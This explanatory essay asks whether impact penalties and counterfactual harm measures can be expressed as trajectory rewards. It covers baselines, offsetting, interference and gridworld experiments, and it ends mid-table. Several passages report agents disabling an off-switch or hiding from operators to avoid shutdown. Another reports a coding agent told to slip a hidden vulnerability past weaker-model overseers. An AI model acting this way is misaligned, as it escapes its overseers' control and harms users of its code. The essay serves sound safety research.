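# Can counterfactual harm and baseline-relative impact penalties be written as trajectory rewards?

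## What are trajectory rewards, and what would it mean to write a penalty as one?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a program or a robot controlled by one, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total numerical reward. A designer writes the reward, and anything the designer leaves out does not affect the total. Suppose the agent has to carry a box across a room, the reward depends only on how soon the box arrives, and a vase stands on the shortest path. The agent breaks the vase because going around it would delay the box and lower the reward, while breaking it has no effect on the reward.

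The designer could add a term for the vase, then one for the lamp and one for the carpet, but the list would have no end and would be wrong in the next room. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, look for a general term instead, an impact penalty. At each time step t the agent receives

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r is the reward for the task, sₜ is the state of the room, aₜ is the agent's action, and sₜ₊₁ is the state that follows. The primed state s′ₜ₊₁ is a *baseline*, a state chosen for comparison, and d measures how far the actual state has departed from it. For instance, relative reachability measures lost access to other states, and attainable utility preservation measures changes in how well the agent could pursue other goals. The number β sets the weight of the penalty relative to the task reward. A flat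 ban on irreversible changes would stop an agent from breaking eggs to make an omelette, however large the reward. With a sensible β, the agent would break the eggs but would not break a vase to save two steps.

A natural baseline is the state the room would have been in if the agent had done nothing, meaning it had taken a no-op action with the same effect as switching it off for that step. The agent did act, so that state never occurred. An ordinary reward scores the history that happened, while a penalty with this baseline compares that history with one that didn't. Measures of harm proposed by other researchers also rely on such a comparison, between how a person fared and how that person would have fared had the agent acted otherwise. If a designer could rewrite these penalties as scores of the actual history alone, anyone with a log of the agent's conduct could compute them without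 a theory of what else might have happened.

### From states to trajectories

An *environment* consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each starting state, and a *transition function* τ. The transition function gives the probability of each next state for every state and action, including actions the agent never takes. A *policy* π gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state. An agent following a policy in an environment produces a *trajectory* ξ = s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, the full sequence of states and actions that occurred.

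An agent in a hall with a room on either side goes into the left room and waits there. Its trajectory is hall, go left, left room, wait, left room, wait. Whether the door would have opened again if the agent had tried the handle is part of τ, not the trajectory.

A *Markov reward* R depends only on the current state and action, or at most on the transition from one state to the next. The return of a trajectory is the sum of these rewards over time,

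G(ξ) = R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

with a discount factor γ below one, so that later rewards weigh less. The value of a policy, J(π), is its expected return, the average of G over the trajectories that the policy might produce.

A *trajectory reward* is any fixed function f from whole trajectories to numbers, and a policy's value is the expected value of f. The score does not have to build up step by step. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) lists it among seventeen ways of stating an objective, as "Functions from Trajectories to Reals". Every Markov reward gives rise to a trajectory reward (take f to be the return G), but not every trajectory reward comes from a Markov reward. Consider the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is just the agent's position.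 *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) points out that no Markov reward makes the four policies that fit this task strictly better than all others. A trajectory reward can express the task by scoring 1 if every action in the sequence is the same and 0 otherwise.

This means that if no trajectory reward can match a penalty, no Markov reward can either. But Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards over whole histories are a reasonable target for learning, because the number of possible histories grows rapidly with their length. Finding a trajectory reward that matches a penalty may therefore answer the question in principle without giving engineers a reward they can use for training.

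*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) makes a related distinction for single decisions. It calls an objective *factual* if it is the expected value of a function of the circumstances, the action and the outcome. Samples of those three are enough to evaluate such an objective, because the function does not take a causal model as an argument. Expected trajectory reward extends this idea to many steps.

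### Expected trajectory reward is linear

The probability of a trajectory under a policy is a product of the agent's choices and the environment's responses:

P(ξ | π) = μ(s₀) · π(a₀ | s₀) · τ(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) · τ(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · …

where μ(s₀) is the probability of starting in s₀. The policy's value is the average of f with these probabilities as weights:

J(π) = Σ P(ξ | π) · f(ξ), with the sum running over all trajectories ξ.

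(For infinite trajectories, an integral replaces the sum, and f must be integrable.) The weights depend on the policy and the transition function, but f does not.

J is therefore linear in the probabilities of trajectories. If a third way of behaving produces the trajectories of π₁ with probability α and those of π₂ with probability 1 − α, its value is αJ(π₁) + (1 − α)J(π₂).

J is generally not linear in the probabilities of *actions*. For example, suppose an agent presses one of two buttons, twice, and f is 1 if it presses the same button both times and 0 otherwise. An agent that tosses a fair coin before each press produces four equally likely trajectories, two of which score 1, so its value is ½. An agent that tosses the coin once and uses the result for both presses has a value of 1. Both agents press each button half the time, but their values differ because J depends only on the probabilities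 of whole trajectories, and those are different for the two agents.

An expected trajectory reward is linear in the trajectory probabilities, which gives a quick test for whether an objective could be written as one. Suppose a designer wants the box delivered with a probability of at least one half and cares about nothing else. Let there be only two possible trajectories, x (delivered) and y (not delivered), so that a policy with delivery probability p has the value p·f(x) + (1 − p)·f(y). The designer is indifferent between p = 0.6 and p = 0.9, so f(x) must equal f(y). But then a policy with p = 0.2 has the same value, even though it fails the designer's requirement. Subramani and colleagues use a similar threshold objective to show that some policy rankings cannot be expressed by any trajectory reward.

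The threshold designer violates independence, an axiom of expected utility theory. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a ranking of lotteries over finitely many outcomes follows the expected value of some function exactly when it is complete and transitive and satisfies continuity and independence. Independence requires that someone who prefers one lottery to another still prefer it when both are mixed with a third lottery in the same proportion. The designer prefers a delivery probability of 0.6 to one of 0.2, but mixing each equally with certain failure reduces them to 0.3 and 0.1, between which the designer is indifferent.

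Subramani and colleagues apply the theorem to reinforcement learning by treating whole trajectories as the outcomes. This step needs care because the theorem concerns preferences over all lotteries, while an agent can bring about only the lotteries that some policy produces in its environment. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note that for reasons like this, results from decision theory only sometimes generalize to sequential problems.

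### What happened, what would happen, and what would have happened

A transition function gives the probabilities of outcomes, but it does not by itself settle what would have happened in a particular case. For that, Richens and colleagues use a *structural causal model*, in which a deterministic function sets each observable variable from its direct causes and an unobserved noise variable. All the randomness in the model comes from the noise, so fixing the noise values determines everything else, including what would have followed from an action that no one took.

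The smallest useful case has one patient and one noise variable, a fair coin. Without treatment, the patient lives if the coin lands heads and dies if it lands tails. There are two hypothetical drugs. The inert drug changes nothing, while the reversing drug swaps the outcomes, so a patient who takes it lives on tails and dies on heads.

| | Heads, untreated | Heads, treated | Tails, untreated | Tails, treated |
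|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inert drug | lives | lives | dies | dies |
| Reversing drug | lives | dies | dies | lives |

A doctor treats the patient, and the patient dies. The *realized* facts are "treated, died" for either drug. The *interventional* quantity is the chance of survival if a doctor gives the treatment, regardless of what happened to any particular patient. It is one half with either drug or with no treatment. The *counterfactual* quantity is the chance that this same patient would have lived without treatment, given the same coin result. To find it, we infer the coin result from the death, then work out what would have happened without treatment. If the drug was inert, the coin landed tails and the patient would have died anyway, so the chance is 0. If it was the reversing drug, the coin landed heads and the patient would have lived, so the chance is 1.

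So two models can agree on every realized and interventional quantity and disagree completely about the counterfactual one. A larger trial would not distinguish them, because half the patients survive in each arm under either drug and no patient is both treated and untreated. The two models also share a transition function τ, which contains only the one-half chances. The trajectory records the realized facts and τ fixes the interventional quantities, but where there is chance, counterfactual quantities in general require the structural model. In a room where every action has one certain result, τ already determines what would have happened to the vase.

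Richens and colleagues give a more realistic version, with a disease that kills half of those who go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway, so the total recovery rate is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. The recovery rates are the same, but only treatment 2 kills patients who would have lived without it. A measure of counterfactual harm penalizes those deaths.

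### Three readings of "can be written as"

Writing a penalty as a trajectory reward means finding an f that is equivalent to the penalized objective. "Equivalent" could mean three things, and whether a penalty can be written this way depends on which one is meant.

On the weakest reading, f only has to have the same best policy as the penalty. Skalse and Abate show that this is easy to achieve for any policy that picks one definite action in each state. The function gives a reward of 0 whenever the agent takes that action and −1 whenever it takes another. The chosen policy always collects 0 and nothing can collect more, so it is optimal, and the reward is even Markov. This works for any penalty, provided that somebody has already found the best policy under it. The resulting reward encodes only which actions that policy takes, and no longer refers to the vases or patients the penalty was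 about.

There are exceptions, but they hardly save this reading. Abel and colleagues point out that if two policies differ only in a state the agent never reaches, no reward can make one of them strictly better from the start. A reward also cannot make "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the *only* best policy in a single round. For trajectory rewards, this is because the value of the mixture is the average of the values of always playing rock, always playing paper and always playing scissors, so at least one of those does at least as well as the mixture.

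A more serious defect appears in the example of the room with the vase. Suppose, for illustration, that delivery adds 10 points and each step subtracts 1. The straight path takes two steps and the detour takes four. The last two columns show the scores after subtracting a light and a heavy penalty for the broken vase.

| Policy | Task reward alone | Penalty of 5 | Penalty of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
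| Take the detour | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Walk through the vase | 8 | 3 | −12 |
| Stand still | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The detour is the best policy under both penalties, but smashing the vase beats standing still only under the light one. If training never discovers the detour, the agent's behaviour depends entirely on how smashing the vase compares with standing still, and we can't infer that from the best policy.

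This is the main reason researchers compare objectives by their *policy ordering*, the ranking of all policies from worst to best. Skalse and Abate observe that it is often impossible to find the optimal policy in complex environments, such as those in robotics, so a reward must also correctly rank the imperfect policies that training might produce. Abel and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid that contains a goal and a fire. If a task specifies only the best route to the goal, it doesn't distinguish an agent that walks into the fire from one that never leaves its starting square. They also consider defining a task as a set of acceptable policies. Subramani and colleagues reply that such a set discards all distinctions among the acceptable policies and among the unacceptable ones, whereas an ordering keeps them.

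Requiring a reward to reproduce the whole ordering of policies is arguably too strict. A reward that ranked every plausible pair of policies correctly and swapped two absurd ones would fail the test, but few engineers would mind. Skalse and Abate leave open how much an agent would lose by pursuing an approximate reward in place of an objective that no Markov reward expresses exactly. Because the test is so strict, a proof that some f reproduces the whole ordering is a strong result, while a proof that none does shows only that there is a mismatch somewhere, which may be small or limited to policies nobody would deploy.

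Two objectives can order policies the same way in two senses, which Skalse and Abate name. The objectives are *contingently equivalent* if they rank all policies alike under one given transition function, and *robustly equivalent* if they do so under every transition function on the same states and actions. Contingent equivalence lets the designer choose f after seeing the environment, while robust equivalence requires a single f, fixed in advance, that works under every transition function. Abel and colleagues proved for Markov rewards that even if a suitable reward exists for each environment separately, there may be no single reward that works in all of them.

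Suppose an agent in a hall can enter a room on the left or a room on the right, and is penalized if it can no longer get back to the hall. In one building the left door locks behind whoever enters, and in another the right door does. An agent that goes left and waits produces the same trajectory in both buildings but is penalized only in the first. Skalse and Abate call a fact about what could or could not happen *modal*, and a fact about what does happen *categorical*. They formalize an objective that depends on modal facts as a reward R(s, a, τ), which takes the transition function τ as an argument.

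### What a penalty depends on

Which of these equivalences a penalty allows depends on the information needed to compute it, and in particular on whether that includes a model of the environment. The penalty for losing the way back to the hall requires a model, because if the agent never tried the door, its log doesn't record whether the door was locked. A penalty for broken vases as such can be computed without one, because the sequence of states includes the breakage.

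The transition function is enough to calculate a penalty that compares average outcomes under two actions. But if the penalty compares what happened to a particular patient with what would have happened to that patient under another action, it also depends on the noise shared by the two courses of events. Even complete knowledge of the transition function can't then distinguish the inert drug from the reversing drug, so two people with the same data can assign different penalties to the same death.

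The score may also depend on the agent's own policy. Subramani and colleagues include in their comparison a kind of objective that scores the probabilities with which the agent chose its action as well as the action itself. Two agents may press the same button, one with certainty and the other on a coin toss, and get different scores for identical logs. In that case π affects the score as well as the weights, so the argument for linearity no longer applies.

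## What do relative reachability and attainable utility preservation compare?

Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation both compare what the agent can still do after acting with what it could have done from the baseline state, rather than measuring damage directly. Breaking a vase raises the penalty because the agent can no longer reach any state in which the vase is whole.

### Relative reachability

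The *reachability* of a state y from a state x depends on how quickly the agent could get from x to y if it tried to do nothing else. Krakovna and colleagues define it as

ρ(x; y) = max E[γᵣ^N]

where N is the number of steps the journey takes, γᵣ is a discount factor no greater than 1, and the maximum runs over all policies. With γᵣ = 0.9, a state two steps away has a reachability of 0.81, the state the agent is already in has 1, and a state it can never get to has 0. With γᵣ = 1 distance stops mattering, and ρ is the highest probability of ever arriving.

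The penalty averages the losses of reachability over the whole set of states S:

d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) Σ max(ρ(s′ₜ; s) − ρ(sₜ; s), 0), with the sum running over all states s.

For each state s, we take its reachability from the baseline state s′ₜ and subtract its reachability from the actual state sₜ. We then sum the positive differences, which are losses, and count the negative ones, which are gains, as zero.

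Krakovna and colleagues work this out for a room where only two vases can change. The room has four states: both vases whole, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. With both whole, the agent can reach all four. Once it has broken the first vase, it can reach only its current state and the one with both broken. Compared with a baseline in which both vases are whole, it has lost access to two of the four states, so the undiscounted penalty is ½. Breaking the second vase too would raise the penalty to ¾. If the second vase is the broken one in the baseline, the penalty for breaking the first is ¼, because the agent has lost access only to the baseline state.

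A simpler measure would be 1 − ρ(sₜ; s′ₜ), the difficulty of getting back to the baseline state. This *unreachability* measure reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, whether it breaks one vase or a hundred. If a task required one irreversible step, the penalty would give the agent no reason to avoid others.

### Attainable utility preservation

Relative reachability gives every state the same weight. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure the agent's options with a set of auxiliary reward functions R₁, R₂, … instead. The agent isn't supposed to pursue these rewards. It is only supposed to remain about as able to pursue them as it would be if it did nothing:

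PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

SCALE(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

Both sums run over the auxiliary rewards, and ∅ is the no-op action. Qᵢ(s, a) is the highest expected discounted total of reward Rᵢ that the agent can get by taking action a in state s and then acting optimally for Rᵢ. R is the task reward, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Dividing by SCALE makes the size of the penalty independent of the units of the auxiliary rewards. This choice of SCALE requires the auxiliary rewards to be positive.

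The Q-values depend on the transition function τ through the standard recursion

Qᵢ(s, a) = Rᵢ(s, a) + γ Σ τ(z | s, a) · max Qᵢ(z, b)

where the sum runs over next states z and the maximum over next actions b. The maximum picks out the best action for Rᵢ at every later step, although the agent is working for R and will often do something else. So the penalty depends on what would follow from actions that may never occur.

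Taking the absolute value penalizes the agent for gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues justify this with the case of an agent that will be switched off unless it intervenes. If the agent hides from its operators, it keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost, and a penalty that counted only losses would not discourage this.

Despite this difference, Krakovna and colleagues write both penalties in the same form, as a weighted sum of differences in value between the baseline state and the actual one. Relative reachability uses reachabilities as the values and counts only decreases, while attainable utility preservation uses the best achievable auxiliary rewards and counts all changes. If each state has its own auxiliary reward, which gives 1 for reaching that state, and the agent can't reach the same state twice in an episode, then the best achievable auxiliary rewards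 are the same as the reachabilities.

### The two rooms

The hall has a room on either side, A and B. The agent can come back from A, but the door to B locks behind it. The only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step that begins in the hall, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

| Action in the hall | Auxiliary reward under the best plan | Q | Penalty | Penalty divided by scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
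| Stay (no-op) | 1, 1, 1, 1, … | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Enter A | 1, 0, 1, 1, … | 9.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Enter B | 1, 0, 0, 0, … | 1 | 9 | 0.9 |

Staying in the hall is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. An agent that enters A can turn back immediately, so it misses only one step in the hall, worth 0.9. An agent that enters B misses every later step, worth 9 in total.

Suppose the agent's task is in room A, and it goes in and never comes out. It collects an auxiliary reward of 1, the same as it would have collected in B. Its penalty is only 0.9, because 8.1 of the 9.1 in the table comes from a walk back to the hall that the agent could take but doesn't. If the door to A had also locked, so that the agent couldn't return, the penalty would have been 9, even though the sequence of states and actions would have been the same.

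With γᵣ = 0.9 and staying in the hall as the baseline, relative reachability also penalizes entering B ten times as much as entering A, though on a different scale. The penalties are about 0.063 for A and 0.63 for B. Without discounting, the penalty is zero for A and ⅔ for B, because two of the three states, the hall and room A, can't be reached from B.

When the designer knows the building, these penalties are fixed numbers that could go into a table of rewards. In a building with the locks swapped, the penalties for A and B would be swapped too.

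### Three baselines

In the two rooms, the baseline is the state that follows if the agent holds still for one step. Two other baselines are common, and each creates its own incentives.

The *starting-state baseline* is the state the agent began in. It works as long as only the agent changes the environment. Krakovna and colleagues give an example of how it fails otherwise, in which a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, the starting state is out of reach, so an agent with this baseline has a reason to take the dish off the belt. They call this *interference*.

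The *inaction baseline* is the state the environment would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that case too, so the agent isn't penalized for its absence. In a variant, the belt carries a vase that breaks if it reaches the end, and the agent is rewarded for taking it off. The vase breaks in the baseline, so a rescued vase counts as a deviation at every later step. The agent can remove the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward. This is called *offsetting*.

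The *stepwise inaction baseline*, which Turner and colleagues introduced, is the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action. The agent incurs the penalty for moving the vase once, at the time of the move, and putting the vase back would not cancel it.

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) writes the baseline as a function b(s₀, sₜ₋₁, t), which uses either the start state and the time, or the previous state. Computing the penalty takes more inputs than these, because it requires simulating the baseline state and measuring how far the actual state deviates from it.

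| Baseline | Current state | Previous state | Start state | Clock time | Simulated baseline state | Transition function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | yes | no | yes | no | no | for the deviation measure |
| Inaction | yes | no | yes | yes | yes, by t no-ops from the start | for the no-ops and the deviation measure |
| Stepwise inaction | yes | yes | no | no | yes, by one no-op from the previous state | for the no-op and the deviation measure |

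The formula for attainable utility preservation uses the previous state and the action instead of the current state, because Qᵢ(s, a) already averages over the states the action may lead to.

The columns for clock time and previous state matter for learning because standard algorithms assume a Markov reward. Vika (Krakovna's forum name) notes in the 2020 post *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* that the stepwise baseline meets this condition, since the path to the previous state makes no difference. The inaction baseline doesn't, because computing it requires knowing how many no-ops to simulate. Two agents in identical states, one five steps into an episode and the other fifty, can therefore receive different penalties. She suggests drawing one baseline state at random from the simulated run of no-ops and keeping it, or comparing whole runs of the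 agent's policy and the no-op policy once, at the start.

She also points out that simulating no-ops requires only a partial model of the environment, one that predicts what happens in each state if the agent does nothing, while simulating the agent's policy requires a complete model. The partial model is enough to compute the baseline state, but working out what the agent could reach from there still requires the results of its other actions, either from a model or from experience.

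### Delayed effects and bad defaults

The stepwise baseline can miss delayed effects. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later. By the time it hits the ground, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing in the last step, so the agent is never penalized for the loss. The usual remedy is an *inaction rollout*, a simulated run of no-ops from the actual state and another from the baseline state. The vase breaks only in the run from the actual state, so the agent is penalized when it lets go. Krakovna and colleagues average over all future steps with discounted weights, while Turner and colleagues compare the two runs at a fixed later step.

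Rollouts introduce another problem. In an example from *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020), an agent has to open the front door to go to the shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase in the house. The rollout includes the broken vase, so the agent is penalized when it opens the door. From then on the broken vase is the default, and the agent gets no reward for closing the door behind it. Under the inaction baseline, it would have a reason to close the door, but also a reason to put the rescued vase back on the belt.

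Krakovna proposes keeping the inaction baseline and rewarding every state in which the task remains done, so that the agent no longer gains by undoing the task. Lindner and colleagues object that many tasks have no finished state, and that an agent that keeps receiving reward after finishing has a reason to avoid being switched off. They conclude that offsetting is an unsolved problem. The choice of baseline also affects whether an agent's preferences stay consistent over time.

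The inaction and stepwise inaction baselines describe what happens by default, which may be terrible. If the agent is driving on a motorway, a no-op probably ends in a crash. Krakovna and colleagues note that spilling coffee over the seats incurs no penalty when compared with a crash. The baseline is meant to avoid penalising the agent for changes it didn't cause, not to model good conduct. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) likewise distinguishes a reference point for measuring impact from a reference value for judging how well an agent performs.

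### When chance is involved

Krakovna and colleagues call their baseline a counterfactual state. The term is accurate in a deterministic environment, but when chance is involved, its accuracy depends on whether the actual and baseline states are compared under the same random outcomes.

Suppose a vase stands at the left end of a windowsill. A gust will hit the left or right end with equal probability and break whatever is there. The agent can do nothing, move the vase to the right end, or hold it safely. The penalty counts a loss of 1 if the vase breaks but is whole in the baseline, where the agent does nothing, and it ignores gains. There are three ways to calculate the expected penalty.

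| Method | Do nothing | Move the vase | Hold the vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the average chances of survival | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Compare with an independently sampled baseline | ¼ | ¼ | 0 |
| Compare under the same gust | 0 | ½ | 0 |

On the first method, moving the vase costs nothing, because it has an even chance of surviving at either end. Attainable utility preservation works this way: each Q-value is already an average over possible outcomes when the formula subtracts one from the other. (Its absolute value would also make the agent pay for holding the vase, since that improves the odds.)

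In the second method, we draw one gust for the actual vase and another for the baseline vase. A quarter of the time, the actual vase breaks and the baseline vase survives, so an agent that does nothing still gets an average penalty of ¼. It can avoid the penalty by holding the vase, which gives it a reason to interfere with the wind.

The 2020 method of Krakovna and colleagues draws its baseline independently in this way. It gives the agent an auxiliary reward for being able to carry out possible future tasks, but counts a task only if a simulated reference agent, which has followed the baseline policy so far, can complete it too. The equations multiply the two agents' transition probabilities, so their random outcomes are independent. For deterministic environments, Krakovna and colleagues show that the reward creates the same incentives as relative reachability and prove that the agent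 never gains by interfering. They leave extending this to stochastic environments for future work, and the windowsill example suggests why that is hard.

The third method holds the noise fixed. Half the time, the gust hits the right end. The vase would then have survived on the left, so the agent broke it by moving it. Of the three methods, only this one distinguishes moving the vase from leaving it alone, and only this one needs a structural causal model. The other two need only the transition function, so they are interventional quantities, whatever they are called.

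Holding the noise fixed isn't obviously better for an impact penalty. Lindner and colleagues discuss chaotic environments, in which a small movement now can change the weather later. With the same initial noise, almost anything the agent does would lead to a different state from the baseline. A heavy penalty would stop the agent from acting at all, and a light one might fail to prevent real damage. Average outcomes may hardly change when the agent takes a step, even if every individual outcome changes.

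### The gridworld experiments

Krakovna and colleagues ran the original tests in gridworlds, small boards on which an agent moves from square to square. They trained agents by Q-learning, which estimates Q-values by trial and error, for 10,000 episodes per run and averaged the results over 20 runs. They tested every combination of the three baselines with unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility. A score of 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 meant undesired behaviour.

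On the sushi board, relative reachability and attainable utility scored 0 with the starting-state baseline, because the agent took the dish off the belt. Both scored close to 1 with either inaction baseline. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8. On the board with the vase on the belt, discounted relative reachability scored 0 with the inaction baseline, because the agent put the vase back, but did well with the stepwise one. On a third board, the agent could push a box into a corner, where it could never retrieve the box, or take a slightly longer path and push the box aside. Unreachability scored 0 there with every baseline, and the other two measures scored close to 1.

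A designer could not expect results this clean in practice. The agents had a perfect model of what a no-op would do. For each penalty, the researchers also tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that scored best on a performance function encoding the desired behaviour. The experiments therefore show what each penalty can achieve when someone who already knows the desired behaviour sets the weight.

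Turner and colleagues used five boards. The agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner (Options), bumping into a person (Damage), disabling its off-switch (Correction), putting a rescued vase back on the belt (Offset) and stopping a pallet on its way to someone (Interference). They drew 30 auxiliary rewards at random and set γ to 0.996 and λ to 0.67. Learning the auxiliary Q-values took 6,000 episodes, and moves were purely random in the first 4,000. Most agents then planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model.

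| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Attainable utility, stepwise baseline | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Same, without a model | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Same, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Same, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
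| Same, decreases only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |

The failures match the arguments for each design choice. The starting-state baseline leads to interference, the inaction baseline leads to offsetting, and an agent penalized only for decreases disables its off-switch. The model-free agent fails the same test because it can't simulate the delayed shutdown. Turner and colleagues therefore attribute relative reachability's poor results to its baseline and its failure to penalize increases, and they expect it would pass all five tests if both were changed.

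It is more surprising that the random auxiliary rewards work, since none of them is defined in terms of crates or people. The researchers found that as few as five were enough. This supports their claim that an action that spoils one goal usually affects many others, though the boards are so small that almost everything is close to the agent.

In Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 experiments, the agents learned the effects of no-ops from experience. On the sushi board, an agent with the future-task reward interfered once per episode without a baseline and never with one. When a neural network replaced exact calculation, the rates were 0.64 without a baseline and 0.05 with one. On the hardest board, which had three boxes and three coins, exact calculation ran out of memory, but the network reduced the average number of side effects per episode from 3 to 1.04.

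### Scores in place of Q-values

Exact Q-values and reachabilities are out of the question for an agent that writes software. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the form of Turner's penalty and replace the Q-values with scores from any source:

Δ(s, a) = Σ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

Here a₀ is a cautious baseline action, and each qᵢ is an overseer's score, which might come from a smaller language model or a simple rule. The agent chooses the action with the highest U(s, a) − λΔ(s, a), where U is its own estimate of how useful the action is. There is no SCALE term, because the method adjusts λ as it goes:

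λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α)

The loss ℓₜ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how bad the last action was, α is the average loss the designer will tolerate, and η is the step size. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.285, and each step without a loss lowers it by 0.015, so the agent becomes much more cautious after a failure and then slowly becomes less cautious.

Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss over the first n steps is at most

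α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/n

where λ₀ is the initial weight and λ̄ is a weight high enough to make the agent always choose the baseline action. If λ̄ were 3 and λ₀ were 0, with η = 0.3, the excess over the target after 300 steps could be at most 11/300, or just under four percentage points. The bound holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary chooses. It does require that the baseline action never cause a loss, that every other action have a positive penalty, and that someone observe the loss after each step. Because the bound covers only an average, the authors warn that the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

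They tested it on 300 programming problems. For each one, a coding agent wrote three patches with different amounts of effort, and half the time it was instructed to hide a vulnerability in the most thorough one. Ten instances of a weaker model scored each patch, and the lowest-effort patch served as the baseline. With targets of 1%, 5%, 10% and 20%, the system chose a sabotaged patch in 1.3%, 5.0%, 9.7% and 17.0% of cases, compared with 55% without oversight. In a text-based adventure game, the rates of ethical violations were 6.2%, 10.9% and 12.7% for targets of 5%, 10% and 15%.

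This penalty still compares the agent's action with one it didn't take, but the formula no longer includes the transition function. Whether the penalty reflects what the agent could do later now depends on the overseers. In the hall with two rooms, an overseer who knew about the lock could score B very differently from staying put. An overseer who saw only two closed doors would probably give A and B the same score, and the difference between 0.9 and 9 would disappear.

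*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps the Q-values. Its agent estimates the value of imagined situations and compares Qᵢ(s, a) with Qᵢ(s, ∅), using the stepwise baseline. The penalty covers only negative effects, the choice that led Turner's agent to disable its off-switch.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) raises the more basic objection that attainable utility preservation and the future-task method protect the agent's own options. Protecting those options often protects other people's interests too, since an agent that breaks a vase can't use it either. But Turner, commenting on Krakovna's post, concedes that a vase on the other side of the planet would never show up in the agent's Q-values. The 2026 proposal instead starts with a constraint on harm to the person affected, and lets the agent pursue its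 own objective only among the actions that satisfy that constraint.

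## What does a measure of counterfactual harm compare?

A measure of counterfactual harm concerns a person's welfare, whereas impact penalties track what the agent could still do. The measure builds on philosophers' *counterfactual comparative account*, under which an action harms a person if and only if she would have been better off on balance had the agent not performed it. Richens and colleagues describe this as the most widely accepted definition of harm, and *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) applies it to the harm an AI system believes its decisions will cause.

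Taken literally, the account compares every action with doing nothing. This goes wrong when a doctor neglects a patient, because it compares doing nothing with itself. Richens and colleagues therefore compare the action with a *default action*, ā, which the person asking the question has to choose. It might be a placebo for a question about a drug, or standard clinical practice for a question about negligence. Their definition of harm doesn't determine the default, just as the definition of a treatment effect doesn't determine what the control group receives.

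### Putting a number on harm

Let x be the context, meaning everything relevant that the action can't influence, such as the patient's medical history. The agent takes action a, the outcome is y, and U(a, x, y) is the utility of the person affected. Given a structural causal model M, the harm is

h(a, x, y; M) = Σ P(Y(ā) = y′ | a, x, y; M) · max(0, U(ā, x, y′) − U(a, x, y))

where Y(ā) is the outcome this person would have had under the default action, and the sum runs over its possible values y′.

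As in the coin example, we infer the noise from what happened and keep it fixed while replacing the action with the default. The maximum sets the difference to zero wherever the default would have been no better. Swapping the two utilities in the formula gives the *benefit*, b.

An agent choosing an action doesn't know the outcome yet, so it averages h over the possible outcomes to get the expected harm. Richens and colleagues prove that expected harm and benefit are connected to expected utility by

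E[U | a, x] − E[U | ā, x] = E[b | a, x] − E[h | a, x]

For any actual outcome and any default outcome, the gain minus the loss equals the difference between the two utilities, and the same holds on average. So an agent that maximizes expected utility will accept any amount of extra harm in exchange for an equal amount of extra benefit.

To change that rate of exchange, they propose a *harm-penalized utility*:

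V(a, x, y; M) = U(a, x, y) − λ · h(a, x, y; M)

The weight λ is the agent's harm aversion. By the decomposition above, maximizing the expected value of V amounts to maximizing E[b] − (1 + λ)E[h]. With λ = 2, the agent needs three units of benefit to make up for one unit of harm.

### Two treatments with the same survival rate

80% of patients survive under each of the treatments described earlier, but only treatment 2 kills some who would have lived without it. Richens and colleagues model this with three independent traits. Half of patients are robust and would recover untreated, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. Patients on treatment 1 live if they are robust or not resistant, and patients on treatment 2 live if they are not allergic. Utility is 1 for survival and 0 for death, and the default is no treatment.

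| What happens to the patient | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lives with or without treatment | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Lives only if treated | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Lives only if untreated | 0 | 0.1 |
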